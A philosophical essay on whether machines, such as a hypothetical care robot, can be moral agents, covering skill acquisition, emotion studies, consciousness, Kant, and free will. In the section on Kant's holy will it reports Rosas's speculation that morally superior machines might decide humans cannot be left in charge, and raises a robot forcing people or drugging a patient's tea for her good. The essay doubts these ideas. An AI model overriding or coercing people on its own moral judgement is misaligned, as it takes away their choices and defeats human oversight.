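McDowell thought a good person is someone who notices what matters. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence for decades, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, tried to explain how people learn to notice it. They described five stages in acquiring any skill and later applied them to ethics. A novice driver changes gear at the speed his instructor gave him. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver makes plans and starts to care how they turn out. A proficient driver immediately sees that he is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert eases off the accelerator without needing to decide.

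The Dreyfuses thought that moral experts also respond mostly without deliberating, and that people fall back on principles when their skill is not enough. To show how little an expert needs to calculate, they had the international chess master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master-level player at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once per second. Kaplan still more than held his own.

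The biologist Francisco Varela defends a similar view in *Ethical Know-How*. He thinks that most good acts are like going to help someone who has just had an accident in front of you. Following the Chinese philosopher Mencius, he holds that anybody would be alarmed to see a child about to fall into a well, and that people become good by extending this response to less obvious cases. Varela also argues that perceiving depends on acting. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and let them see only in pairs, while one walked about and pulled the other in a small carriage. Although both kittens in a pair saw much the same things, those that had walked behaved normally afterwards, while those that had ridden bumped into things as if blind.

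Kaplan's games are good evidence that people can judge well without a chain of reasoning, which supports McDowell against the claim about rules. But a program can work without one too. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a neural network that chooses a chess move from the position on the board, without looking ahead at replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human players in fast online games. Networks also learn to recognise objects from photographs without ever moving, so not every system needs the movement that the kittens needed.

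Ethics may be harder to learn than chess because moral choices don't end in a clear win or loss. The Dreyfuses think that learners rely on their own feelings instead. Hubert Dreyfus cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses, who became experts only if they stayed involved enough to be upset by their mistakes and pleased by their successes. A machine that feels nothing has to rely on people to correct it. Their corrections could still be enough for it to reach correct verdicts, if those people have learned well.

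### Verdicts after brain damage

If feelings guide moral judgement, people whose feelings have changed should judge differently. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily feelings, such as a tightening stomach, mark some options as bad before a person has reasoned about them. He thought this depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain above the eyes. People with damage there usually keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules, but often show little guilt or embarrassment.

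In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with damage to this area, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve people without brain damage. The six patients answered like everyone else when a scenario had nothing to do with morality, and when the harm was indirect. They also agreed with the others in easy cases, such as whether you may abandon your baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. But they were considerably more willing to say yes in 13 hard cases about directly harming one person for the sake of several, such as whether you may smother your crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone in your hiding place.

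Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues found much the same in seven other patients that year. In 2010 Young and colleagues found that nine such patients were more lenient than other participants toward people who try to harm someone and fail, for instance by putting something they mistake for poison in a friend's coffee. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported that people who had suffered the damage in childhood were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules, and even of hurting people, when it served the agent's own interests. Patients who suffer the damage as adults don't show this pattern.

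These groups are small, and the studies don't establish which verdicts are correct. A utilitarian could say that the damage freed the patients of a prejudice against saving more people, but their leniency towards poisoners is harder to defend. A lack of feeling also doesn't explain all of their behaviour. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that such patients rejected unfairly low offers of money more often than other people did, which looks like anger, since refusing left them with nothing.

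The patients also had ordinary bodies and had felt pain all their lives. So the studies are evidence that human brains use emotion to reach some moral verdicts, but other systems might reach them in another way. The childhood cases suggest that emotion matters most while a person is still learning. People who lose some of it as adults seem to keep much of what they learned through it. A program trained on the verdicts of people with normal emotions might likewise benefit from their learning without going through that learning itself.

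### Disgust

Experiments on disgust seemed to offer more direct evidence that the body influences moral judgement. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often". The participants judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. Some even condemned Dan, a student representative who "often" picked discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that a foul smell or a filthy desk also made judgements harsher, chiefly among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues found the same effect with a bitter drink in a study of 57 students.

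Later research has found little or no such effect. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. If people's ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, disgust would make the ratings about two points harsher. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01. Eleven research groups then repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people. In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that the combined effect was smaller than in the original study and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

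Even a large effect would have been a poor argument for giving machines bodies. A smell in the room has nothing to do with whether Dan did anything wrong, so a judge influenced by it would be less reliable.

### Moral zombies

Feelings might matter to moral agency even if they made no difference to anyone's verdicts. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies who give to charity, insult people and betray them much as we do, but never feel guilt, joy or sympathy. She compares algorithms to such creatures, although algorithms duplicate only some of what people do. Her argument that neither can be moral agents goes roughly like this:

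1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, one must understand what it is to harm or benefit someone, and care about it.
3. A being that has never felt pain or pleasure can't understand this.
4. It can't care about anything either, because caring requires feeling.
5. Zombies and algorithms feel neither pain nor pleasure.
6. So they are not moral agents, however well they behave.

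Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a *reason* to help. The robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. Véliz doesn't think more intelligence would change this. Getting better at chess, for example, would not give a chess program moral objections to its work, though a program that had such objections could shut itself down in protest.

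Véliz also doubts that algorithms will reach the right verdicts, because a rule against making people cry would need an exception for vaccinating children, and probably others. Like Clara's trouble with honesty, this is an objection to a list of rules whether or not the robot feels anything, so the argument about feeling has to rest on what it takes to be a moral agent.

### People who have never felt pain

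A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes Paul, a 34-year-old man with this condition, who has broken bones hundreds of times. As a child he jumped off the garage roof and broke both his legs, because he enjoyed the attention he got in hospital. He says he finds it hard to show empathy to people in pain.

Véliz describes a zombie who is stepping on a woman's foot and stops when she says it hurts. Since the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz thinks it is unclear whether it is responding to the woman's reason. But Paul has never felt physical pain either, and if he moved his foot because the woman said it hurt, he would surely be responding to her reason. So a person can act on the fact that something hurts without knowing from experience how pain feels.

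Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested what people born unable to feel pain understand about it in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). These participants rated painful situations described in words much as other people did, and were about as ready to infer pain from a facial expression. But they gave lower and more variable ratings to videos of injuries in which nobody winced or cried out. Those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, which was not so in the comparison group.

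In a later study, Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of people watching others in pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, two regions involved in feeling pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, responded both in people born unable to feel pain and in the comparison group. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* instead says that brain areas related to empathy respond less in these patients when there are no emotional cues. The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers suggested the patients make up for what they can't simulate by taking the other person's perspective.

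Most people probably use their own sense of pain to understand other people's. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that people's brains responded less to others' pain when hypnosis had dulled their own. People born unable to feel pain seem to understand it in another way, which works less well when the victim shows no sign of being hurt.

Véliz can accept all this. She says you don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Paul knows grief and heartbreak. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, the researcher Marco Loggia asks how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. Presumably we compare the dog's injury with something that has hurt us, and Paul may compare a broken arm with a loss.

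Step 3 therefore has to mean that a moral agent needs at least some good or bad feelings. Only a person with no such feelings could test that claim, so Paul is not a counterexample. But his case weakens the original reason for believing it, which was that you can understand a harm only by having felt it. Paul can understand the harm of a broken arm without having felt it, by listening to people and drawing on feelings of another kind. Véliz needs to explain why those feelings are essential when so much of Paul's understanding comes from listening.

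### Agents that feel nothing

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies to Véliz that a moral agent need not feel anything. She distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, what an experience is like for the person who has it, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, memory and other uses. She thinks a moral agent needs only access consciousness, and defends this for each of the main abilities that moral agency seems to require.

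Semler says there is a third-person concept of pain as well as a first-person one. Someone with only the third-person concept can know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain changes people's behaviour. She thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. For moral understanding, she uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words and applying it to a similar case. None of these seems to require a feeling.

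Véliz says that an agent has to *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler replies that people often decide this way, but that not every agent must. Sometimes a person does the right thing while her feelings pull the other way. This is a good reply about particular decisions. A tired nurse may feel nothing as she checks a dose for the fourth time, and still check it for the patient's sake. But she can feel concern on other days, so her case doesn't show that an agent could lack feelings entirely.

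Caring is the hardest part for Semler to explain. She points out that Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything about the marker. But Thea wants the marker for the sake of something else, which Semler traces to a desire to share her knowledge. Semler says this desire need not involve any feeling either. Véliz would ask what makes it matter to Thea whether anyone learns anything. On a functional account of desire, it matters to her if it guides what she plans, gives up and goes back to after an interruption. The two philosophers' real disagreement seems to be over whether this amounts to caring, and no experiment will settle it, because a zombie would behave in the same way.

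The case of psychopaths doesn't settle the question either. Véliz says that they can be highly intelligent and still fail to appreciate moral reasons because they lack remorse and sympathy. Semler replies that they might understand morality but still be bad moral agents, as many people are. Both views are consistent with psychopaths' ability to say what others consider wrong.

Véliz's practical argument is stronger. We want to know who the moral agents are partly so that we can hold them to account. She says that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot doesn't value its freedom, and that blaming it would let its makers escape responsibility. Semler accepts that praising an agent without feelings to make it happy would be out of place, but thinks that such an agent could still deserve praise. Both can be right, because holding someone responsible involves several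 things. We can judge that a robot without feelings acted wrongly, and for bad reasons, even though punishment and remorse make no sense for it.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who are also responsible for them. She argues that existing AI systems lack the moral understanding and responsiveness to reasons that moral agency requires. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she adds that even fully competent moral agents without consciousness would differ from us in their moral status and in what they feel, which is a reason to leave some decisions to humans.

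Others have given different arguments against the consciousness condition. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that people are good at telling who is a moral agent, although they don't know who is conscious. Because one could object that we do know this about other humans, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. Even then, a concept can have a condition that its users can't check. People could identify gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about its atomic number. *Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses systems that are stipulated to have no experiences, and cites several recent accounts of personhood or moral agency that don't seem to require any. By contrast, Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, notes that on some plausible views, autonomy itself entails phenomenal consciousness. If one of these views is true and moral agents must be autonomous,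 Semler's agent is impossible.

Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015) explains Levy's thesis that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. But according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, Levy counts a state as conscious if the mind broadcasts it to all its subsystems. A computer might broadcast states this way without feeling anything. King and Carruthers's *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) argues that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it.

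Requiring consciousness also excludes machines only if they can't be conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22% rejected this or leaned towards rejecting it. Véliz allows that robots might one day have values of their own. She thinks this would be because they could feel, not because they could compute, and that they would probably need bodies similar to ours.

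### Sensors, pain and text

Robots already have bodies of a sort. A care robot has cameras, a gripper and pressure sensors that stop it from squeezing a hand too hard. This partly answers Varela, because the robot can learn by moving about and touching things. A body also helps the robot reach verdicts, since in the kitchen it can detect that Mrs Novak is holding her hip. But having a body does little to answer Véliz. *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes a condition called pain asymbolia, in which people can tell exactly where a pain is and how strong it is, but don't mind it. At best, a robot that registers damage to its gripper is like these people, detecting the damage without minding it.

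Functionalists about the mind think that a state is pain because of what it does, not what it is made of. Injury typically causes pain, which typically causes distress, wincing and efforts to make it stop. On this view, a robot could be in pain if it had a state that played this whole role, which would include interrupting what the robot was doing, changing its priorities and making it wary the next time. A functionalist can therefore agree with Véliz that moral agents must feel, and disagree only with the claim that machines can't. Véliz discusses a bolder functionalism, on which acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one, but a functionalist about pain need not accept that.

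A language model without sensors can still learn from what embodied people have written. Danziger's study gives this some support, since its participants matched other people when they had only a verbal description of the painful event. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared the language model GPT-3.5 with people's average moral judgements of 464 short scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95. Some of these scenarios may well have been in the model's training data, but a system clearly doesn't need a body to learn a great deal about what people consider wrong. It will probably do worse with harms that people seldom write about, just as Danziger's participants did worse when nobody in the video cried out. This reply concerns only the claim about verdicts, because reading about toothache doesn't give a model the experience of having one.

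### Being alive

Parthemore and Whitby (2012) set a higher standard in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*. They think a moral agent must be alive and self-aware, have a suitable body, live among other moral agents, and be able to communicate its moral agency through signs. It also needs a concept of morality that lets it move between principles and cases.

Parthemore and Whitby use "alive" to mean autopoietic, or self-producing, which doesn't require being made of cells. They borrow the idea from Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana. An autopoietic system continually makes the parts that keep it going, including its own boundary. A cell, for example, makes the membrane that holds in the chemicals that make the membrane. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars and people have to build and repair it. Parthemore and Whitby think that things can have meaning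 only for a system with a stake in its own survival. Food matters to a cell because a cell falls apart without it, but nothing matters in this way to a program whose goals come from its designers.

An agent plausibly needs something at stake, but it is less clear that this has to be its own survival. People sometimes die for others, and we don't think they understand morality any less for it. A robot that had to keep itself going would also have a motive to put itself before Mrs Novak. Parthemore and Whitby say that anyone who calls a lifeless machine a moral agent has to explain why, but they don't claim to have proved that moral agents must be alive. Semler's paper is an attempt at such an explanation.

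A simulated body in a simulated world might meet their conditions. Parthemore and Whitby warn that a model of a moral agent is not the same as a moral agent. Some simulations do reproduce the real thing, since a simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated storm makes nobody wet. If the aim is only to reach moral verdicts, a simulated body works like the calculator, because a simulation of a person's brain could include the signals it receives from her racing heart. Whether the simulation would be a moral agent is disputed. Functionalists think simulated pain would be real pain, while their critics think it would be no more real than simulated rain, so running the simulation wouldn't settle the dispute.

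### Obligations of one's own

Mrs Novak's daughter ought to visit her even if a stranger need not. Philosophers who write about care, such as Nel Noddings and Eva Kittay, think such relationships are central to ethics and moral theories have neglected them. Alasdair MacIntyre adds that we owe care to the helpless partly because someone looked after each of us when we were helpless, as children or in illness.

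This doesn't count against the claim about verdicts, because a program's input can include the relationship, as with the father on the beach. The difficulty is about what the robot itself owes anyone, since it had no upbringing.

But not every obligation depends on a shared history. Semler imagines TJ, an extraterrestrial with an unknown physiology who arrives on Earth and speaks English. TJ has no family here and has never depended on anyone, but it would still be wrong for TJ to destroy someone's home if TJ can understand why people mind losing theirs. So a machine that lacks relationships and vulnerability may not have a daughter's obligations, but this lack doesn't by itself excuse it from the duty not to harm.

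A relationship can also begin between a robot and a person. Suppose the robot tells Mrs Novak every morning that it will be back at noon, and after a year she plans her day around it. If one day it doesn't come, she has lost something and is owed an apology. A nurse's apology would mean something partly because the nurse would be ashamed and would want to regain her trust. The robot could produce the same words, but if it feels nothing and has nothing to lose, Mrs Novak would have good reason to want an apology from the hospital.

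## What the capacity to act wrongly consists in

Whether the robot wrongs Mrs Novak by not coming back at noon depends on why it doesn't come. The same is true of people, and it is easier to start with a person. Suppose a nurse called Petra has promised to come at noon and take Mrs Novak to her sister's birthday lunch. At one o'clock Mrs Novak is still sitting by the door in her coat. There are at least six possible explanations:

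| Kind of failure | Why Petra isn't there | What is missing for wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A lorry has overturned and blocked the only road | An alternative |
| Error | She misread the timetable and took a bus going the other way | A motive for breaking the promise |
| Malfunction | She fainted in her kitchen | Control of her body |
| Compulsion | She has an obsessive disorder and keeps going back to check that the gas is off | Control of what she does |
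| Ignorance | Mrs Novak moved last week, nobody told Petra, and she is ringing the old doorbell | Knowledge that she is breaking the promise |
| Wrongdoing | She is in a café with a friend, remembers the promise and stays because she is enjoying herself | Nothing |

The table suggests four conditions for acting wrongly: the agent grasps the reason against the act, has a motive for doing it, controls what she does and has an alternative. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick says in *The Methods of Ethics* that we don't attribute unconscious or mechanical movements to the person, although we may call their consequences bad. Petra's fainting fit, for example, spoils Mrs Novak's day, but Petra has done nothing wrong.

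If Petra forgot her promise, she had no motive for breaking it and wasn't thinking of the reason to keep it, but Mrs Novak might still blame her. Often the fault lies in an earlier choice, such as not bothering to write the visit down. So the four conditions describe doing wrong knowingly, which isn't the only thing people deserve blame for. The capacity to act wrongly is slightly broader, since it requires only that the agent has *reason* to see the act as wrong. If Petra tells herself that old people don't mind waiting, she doesn't see that staying in the café is wrong, but she has every reason to see it.

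The need for an alternative is the most controversial condition. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described cases where someone has no alternative but seems responsible anyway. Suppose Petra's friend is a hypnotist who would have made her stay if she had shown any sign of deciding to leave. She shows none, so he does nothing. She could not have left, but she stays for her own reasons, and it seems fair to blame her as much as if he had not been there. Some critics reply that she still had a small alternative, because she could have begun to decide otherwise.

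A care robot can fail in the first five ways, or in ways much like them. Someone blocks the lift, the robot misreads its map, its battery dies, a software fault sends it back to check the same door forty times, or nobody tells it that Mrs Novak has moved. The sixth row is harder to fill. If the robot stays on its charger because it gives a full battery more weight than a promise, that could be wrongdoing or just bad design.

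### Acting against one's own judgement

Petra may stay in the café even though she thinks she ought to go. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and Socrates denied that it ever happens. Donald Davidson explained in 1970 why it is puzzling. Three claims all seem true, but they also seem to contradict one another:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, she will do x if she does either of them intentionally.
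2. If someone judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more than y.
3. Sometimes a person judges that, all things considered, x would be better than y, and intentionally does y.

Davidson's solution is that the second and third claims involve different kinds of judgement. A judgement that x is better "all things considered" is relative to a set of reasons, just as the judgement that rain is likely given the falling barometer is relative to the barometer reading. You can accept that rain is likely given the barometer without concluding that it is likely outright, since you may also have seen a forecast of dry weather. Petra likewise judges that going is better given all her reasons, but judges outright that staying is better, and she acts on the outright judgement. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational, because she has already taken all her reasons into account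 and has no further reason to judge differently.

This fits some cases better than others. Many weak-willed people seem to think outright "I should go" while they order another coffee. Critics of Davidson therefore reject the second claim and say that what people want most can differ from what they judge best. Davidson also notes that weakness of will need not be immoral. His example is a man who is comfortable in bed and remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges it better to stay there for once, but he gets up and brushes them.

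Even if Petra wants to stay more than she wants to go, she plausibly differs from someone with a compulsion because a stronger reason would have made her leave. If Mrs Novak had rung to say that she had fallen, Petra would have left the café at once. In the version where she keeps checking the gas, she would have been desperate to leave after the same call but would still have gone back to the stove.

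A program that scores every option and takes the highest-scoring one can't be weak-willed, because its choice always matches its ranking unless something breaks. A machine might come closer to weakness of will if one part evaluated plans and another part, trained separately, chose what to do. One could then test it as with Petra, by seeing whether it would leave its charger for a stronger reason.

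Some philosophers think people can also choose something *because* it is bad. Augustine remembered stealing pears as a boy, although he had better ones at home, and throwing most of them to the pigs. He said he had loved the wrongdoing itself. According to an old and still popular view, people always see some good in what they choose. For Augustine, that good was perhaps the company, since he admits he would not have stolen the pears alone. Kant also denied that human beings adopt evil as a motive in its own right. Whoever is right, Petra can act wrongly without malice, simply by wanting something else more than she wants to keep her promise. A machine's capacity to act wrongly would not require malice either.

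### Kant's holy will

It is less clear that a moral agent has to be able to do wrong. Kant describes a "holy" will, such as God's, which cannot be tempted. Human beings experience the moral law as a command because they often want to do something else. A holy will follows the law of its own accord, so there is no point in telling it what it ought to do. Kant still thought such a will is free.

In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), Sidgwick objected that Kant uses "freedom" for two different things. People have what Sidgwick calls Good or Rational Freedom to the extent that they act in accordance with reason. Ordinary speech gives this sense some support, since we call people slaves of their appetites but never slaves of reason. Neutral or Moral Freedom is the power to choose between good and evil, and people use it just as much when they choose evil. Kant needs the neutral kind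 to explain how a thief can deserve blame. But he also describes freedom as a kind of causality that follows "immutable laws", which for a free will are the laws of morality. Sidgwick argues that Kant must mean the rational kind here, because a will that is free in this sense follows the moral law and can't use its freedom to disobey it.

If freedom is obedience to reason, Petra was not free in the café, and she has much the same excuse as if she had been unable to leave the stove. But if freedom is neutral, Kant has to give up an idea that many readers find inspiring, that we are our true selves when we do right and are only driven by nature when we do wrong. Sidgwick points out that on the neutral view a scoundrel expresses himself in a bad life as fully as a saint does in a good one.

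In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguishes the will (*Wille*), which lays down the moral law, from the power of choice (*Willkür*). He says that only the power of choice is free, and that the will is neither free nor unfree. Petra's own reason tells her to keep her promise, and she chooses not to. Kant's distinction answers much of Sidgwick's objection, because her choice can be free even though it goes against the law her reason gives her.

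In the same book, however, Kant refuses to define freedom of choice as "the ability to make a choice for or against the law". In *Kant on Freedom* (2023), Ware traces this refusal to a dispute among Kant's early readers. In 1788 Johann August Heinrich Ulrich argued that if a free will necessarily follows the moral law, it is not really free. Karl Leonhard Reinhold proposed that freedom is the capacity to choose for or against the law, and in 1792 Kant seemed to agree. A year later Leonhard Creuzer objected that nothing could then explain why someone chose one way rather than the other, so the choice would be mere chance.

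Ware argues that Kant consistently held that freedom is a one-way power, though many scholars think he changed his mind twice. On this view, we have the ability to follow the moral law, and we can fail to follow it, but failing is not a further ability. One could compare this to people who can add but sometimes get sums wrong. Getting sums wrong isn't a second skill, and someone who never did it would lack nothing. In the same way, a holy will lacks nothing that makes us free.

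The comparison works well for the holy will but less well for Petra, because a wrong sum is an error, whereas she stays in the café on purpose. According to Ware, Kant thinks we must take responsibility for such acts although we can't explain how they come about. But that explanation is what we would most need in order to tell whether a machine could do the same.

### Praise without an alternative

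Susan Wolf suggested in 1980 that praise and blame have different requirements. Petra deserves blame for staying away only if she could have come. But if she comes because she can't bear to leave an old woman waiting, she deserves praise even though she could not have done otherwise. We are praising someone when we say "he couldn't hurt a fly". Wolf thinks responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has shown that she has this ability, whether or not she could also have done wrong.

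One could object that "couldn't" in these examples means "wouldn't". Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities asked him to take back his criticism of the Church. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that Luther could have taken it back, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. If this is right, people who couldn't hurt a fly do have an alternative, and praising them doesn't show that praise is possible without one. A holy will is a better test, because it could not abandon its values. Wolf's view allows us to praise such a will, and it is hard to see what we would gain by making it corruptible.

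A lookup table that gives perfect verdicts can't be tempted either, but it deserves no praise, because it doesn't act for reasons. So we can infer very little about whether a machine is a moral agent from its inability to do wrong. If Wolf is right, a moral agent need not be able to act wrongly, as long as it can grasp moral reasons and act on them. We could hold an agent that can't act wrongly responsible in the sense of giving it credit, but we could never properly blame it for doing wrong, and blame is a large part of what people mean when they ask whether a machine could be responsible.

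### Would it be wrong to build one?

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that anyone who built a machine to follow Kant's ethics would violate Kant's ethics. A Kantian moral agent has to be both rational and free, and Tonkens thinks the machine would be only rational. In *The Holy Will of Ethical Machines*, Rosas (2012) finds three reasons in Tonkens's work why the machine would not be free: its program would determine what it does, people would create it only as a means to their own ends, and it would be unable to act immorally, as we would want. A machine that understood Kant would see its own existence as contrary to the moral law, and Tonkens speculates that it might even destroy itself to preserve morality.

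White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, calls this a "seemingly impossible challenge", because the machine has to be free while its makers want it to be "perfectly, not merely reliably, ethical". Rosas thinks that Tonkens's reasons all fail:

- A machine that follows a program can still choose between several procedures and learn new ones, so that two machines with the same program may come to act differently. The freedom that matters morally is being able to see one's own interests and defend them when people make common rules.
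- People don't choose the range of lives open to them either. A robot built as a clown for children's parties could ask to learn another job when nobody wanted clowns any more.
- Kant didn't deny that a holy will is free, so an inability to act immorally is no reason to deny that a machine is free.

The reply about the holy will is the most interesting. Natural selection gave people both moral feelings and a tendency to cheat, and Rosas sees no reason to build that tendency into machines. He expects them to be morally better than we are and to know that they are. They might look at what we have done about climate change or industrial meat production and conclude that they shouldn't leave such things to us. Giving them full moral freedom would risk a conflict with them, but stopping them from judging us would make them the unfree rational beings that Tonkens finds abhorrent.

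This assumes that people do wrong mainly out of selfishness, but they also do wrong out of loyalty, zeal or affection. A care robot with no selfish motives might put a tablet in Mrs Novak's tea because it wanted her to be well. The robots that Rosas imagines might force people to do what is best for the planet, and it is far from certain that this would be right. To have a holy will, a machine would need to have no goals that could ever lead it away from what morality requires, and leaving out selfishness and our other particular temptations doesn't guarantee that. Even then, it could break promises by accident, by mistake, through ignorance or because its battery died.

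*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* takes a position closer to Tonkens's. It argues that a robot could experience the moral law as an "ought" only if it were able to act immorally, and that we can hold an agent morally accountable only if it experiences the law this way. The paper concludes that we can't morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behaviour. Wolf could accept that an agent must be able to act immorally to deserve blame, but not that it must be able to do so to deserve praise.

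Several others agree that we should not give machines the capacity to act wrongly. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, Rosas says that machines should not be free to abandon moral thinking out of self-interest. In the same paper, Anderson and Anderson say that they don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and that a machine's designers and builders should take the blame if it does. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue that robots can't meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and that it is permissible to prevent them from becoming moral persons. These are reasons not to build a machine that can act wrongly, but they don't show that building one is impossible.

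### List's conditions for free will

Christian List thinks that an AI system could have free will. List proposes three conditions, which he applies to people, animals and machines alike:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

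List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does. Suppose we explain why the robot stayed on its charger by saying that it could have gone to Mrs Novak or charged its battery, compared the two and preferred to charge. This explanation assumes that the robot had options. It also assumes that the preference made a difference, which we can test. If it did, the robot would have left the charger without that preference, and would stay again in similar circumstances with it.

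The obvious objection is that a computer runs a deterministic program. Its exact state at 11:50 settles what it will do at noon, so there seems to be only one thing it can do. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. At the level of agency, we describe the robot as having a battery at 60%, remembering its promise and considering whether to go. Millions of exact states of its memory fit this description. Some of them lead to its going and others to its staying. If g(s) is the description that fits an exact state s, and f(s) is the act that the state leads to, one can put the idea like this:

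$$\text{act } a \text{ is possible under description } m \iff g(s)=m \text{ and } f(s)=a \text{ for some } s.$$

Both acts are possible under the description, although each exact state leads to only one of them. List thinks this is the sense of "possible" that matters for free will, because agents and choices exist only at the level of that description, not in single transistors or neurons.

This reasoning could easily prove too much. If we describe a die only as "rolling across the table", it could land on any of its six sides, but it doesn't choose one. List can reply that dice have no goals and that we gain nothing by treating them as agents. He denies that thermostats and simple chess computers have free will for the same reason, since we can explain what they do perfectly well as mechanisms. Such an explanation may be impossible in practice for a sufficiently complex AI system.

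That seems to make free will depend on our ignorance, since a better tool for inspecting the robot's program might take its free will away. List tries to avoid this by arguing that when we need to treat a system as an agent to explain it usefully, that need is evidence of a capacity the system really has. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that you can drive, but it doesn't make you able to. The strength of this evidence depends on why the other explanations fail. If they fail only because the program is long and badly written, the evidence is weak.

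Free will of this kind doesn't require unpredictability. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he will order something else, but he still chooses his drink. List doesn't claim that current AI systems have free will. Frank Martela claims that agents built on large language models do, and List reports that Martela calls it "functional" free will, as opposed to "physical" free will. List thinks the functional kind is the only kind, and he dislikes the distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate.

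List's three conditions correspond closely to having a motive, an alternative and control, but they leave out a grasp of the reason against the act. List agrees that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. He thinks the great apes probably have free will but largely lack this capacity. A robot might be like them, able to choose its charger over Mrs Novak but unable to see anything wrong with doing so. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether it would also have to feel something.

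### Intentions of its own

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computers can never be moral agents. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: an agent has an internal state of beliefs, desires and an intention to act; the agent's body does something; the internal state causes that behavior; the behavior has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers can meet the last four. They fail the first because they have no mental states, and above all because they have no "intendings to act" that come from their own freedom.

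In Johnson's example, John and Jack have exactly the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Johnson says John formed an intention that Jack did not, and that this came from John's freedom. She admits this is somewhat mysterious.

Creuzer found the same mystery in Kant. If nothing in John's beliefs, desires or character explains why he shot Mary when Jack didn't, it is hard to see why the difference is to John's discredit rather than just bad luck. If something does explain it, a machine might have something similar. Johnson replies that some computers may be non-deterministic, but that we have no way of knowing whether they are non-deterministic in the way humans are. This would justify doubt about whether a machine can be a moral agent, but not her conclusion that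 computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

Her account of who is responsible is more convincing. A landmine that kills a child years after a war works without anyone's help, but it is there because someone designed it and someone else buried it. Johnson says the same of a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the internet, infects them with a worm and learns to do so more efficiently. If its designer and user don't know exactly what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's computers. So the makers of a machine can't escape blame by saying that it surprised them. But it doesn't follow that only the makers could ever be to blame, since two people can both be fully responsible for the same burglary.

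### Motives that someone else chose

Another argument is that a machine's motives can't be its own because its designers chose them. Suppose someone secretly manipulates Petra's brain so that she stops caring about promises and wants only to sit in cafés. She then does what she wants, but most people would blame the manipulator. According to the argument, designers do something similar to every machine they build, since they decide what it will aim at. Letting the machine rewrite its own goals would not help, because it would have to judge the new goals by standards that came from the old ones.

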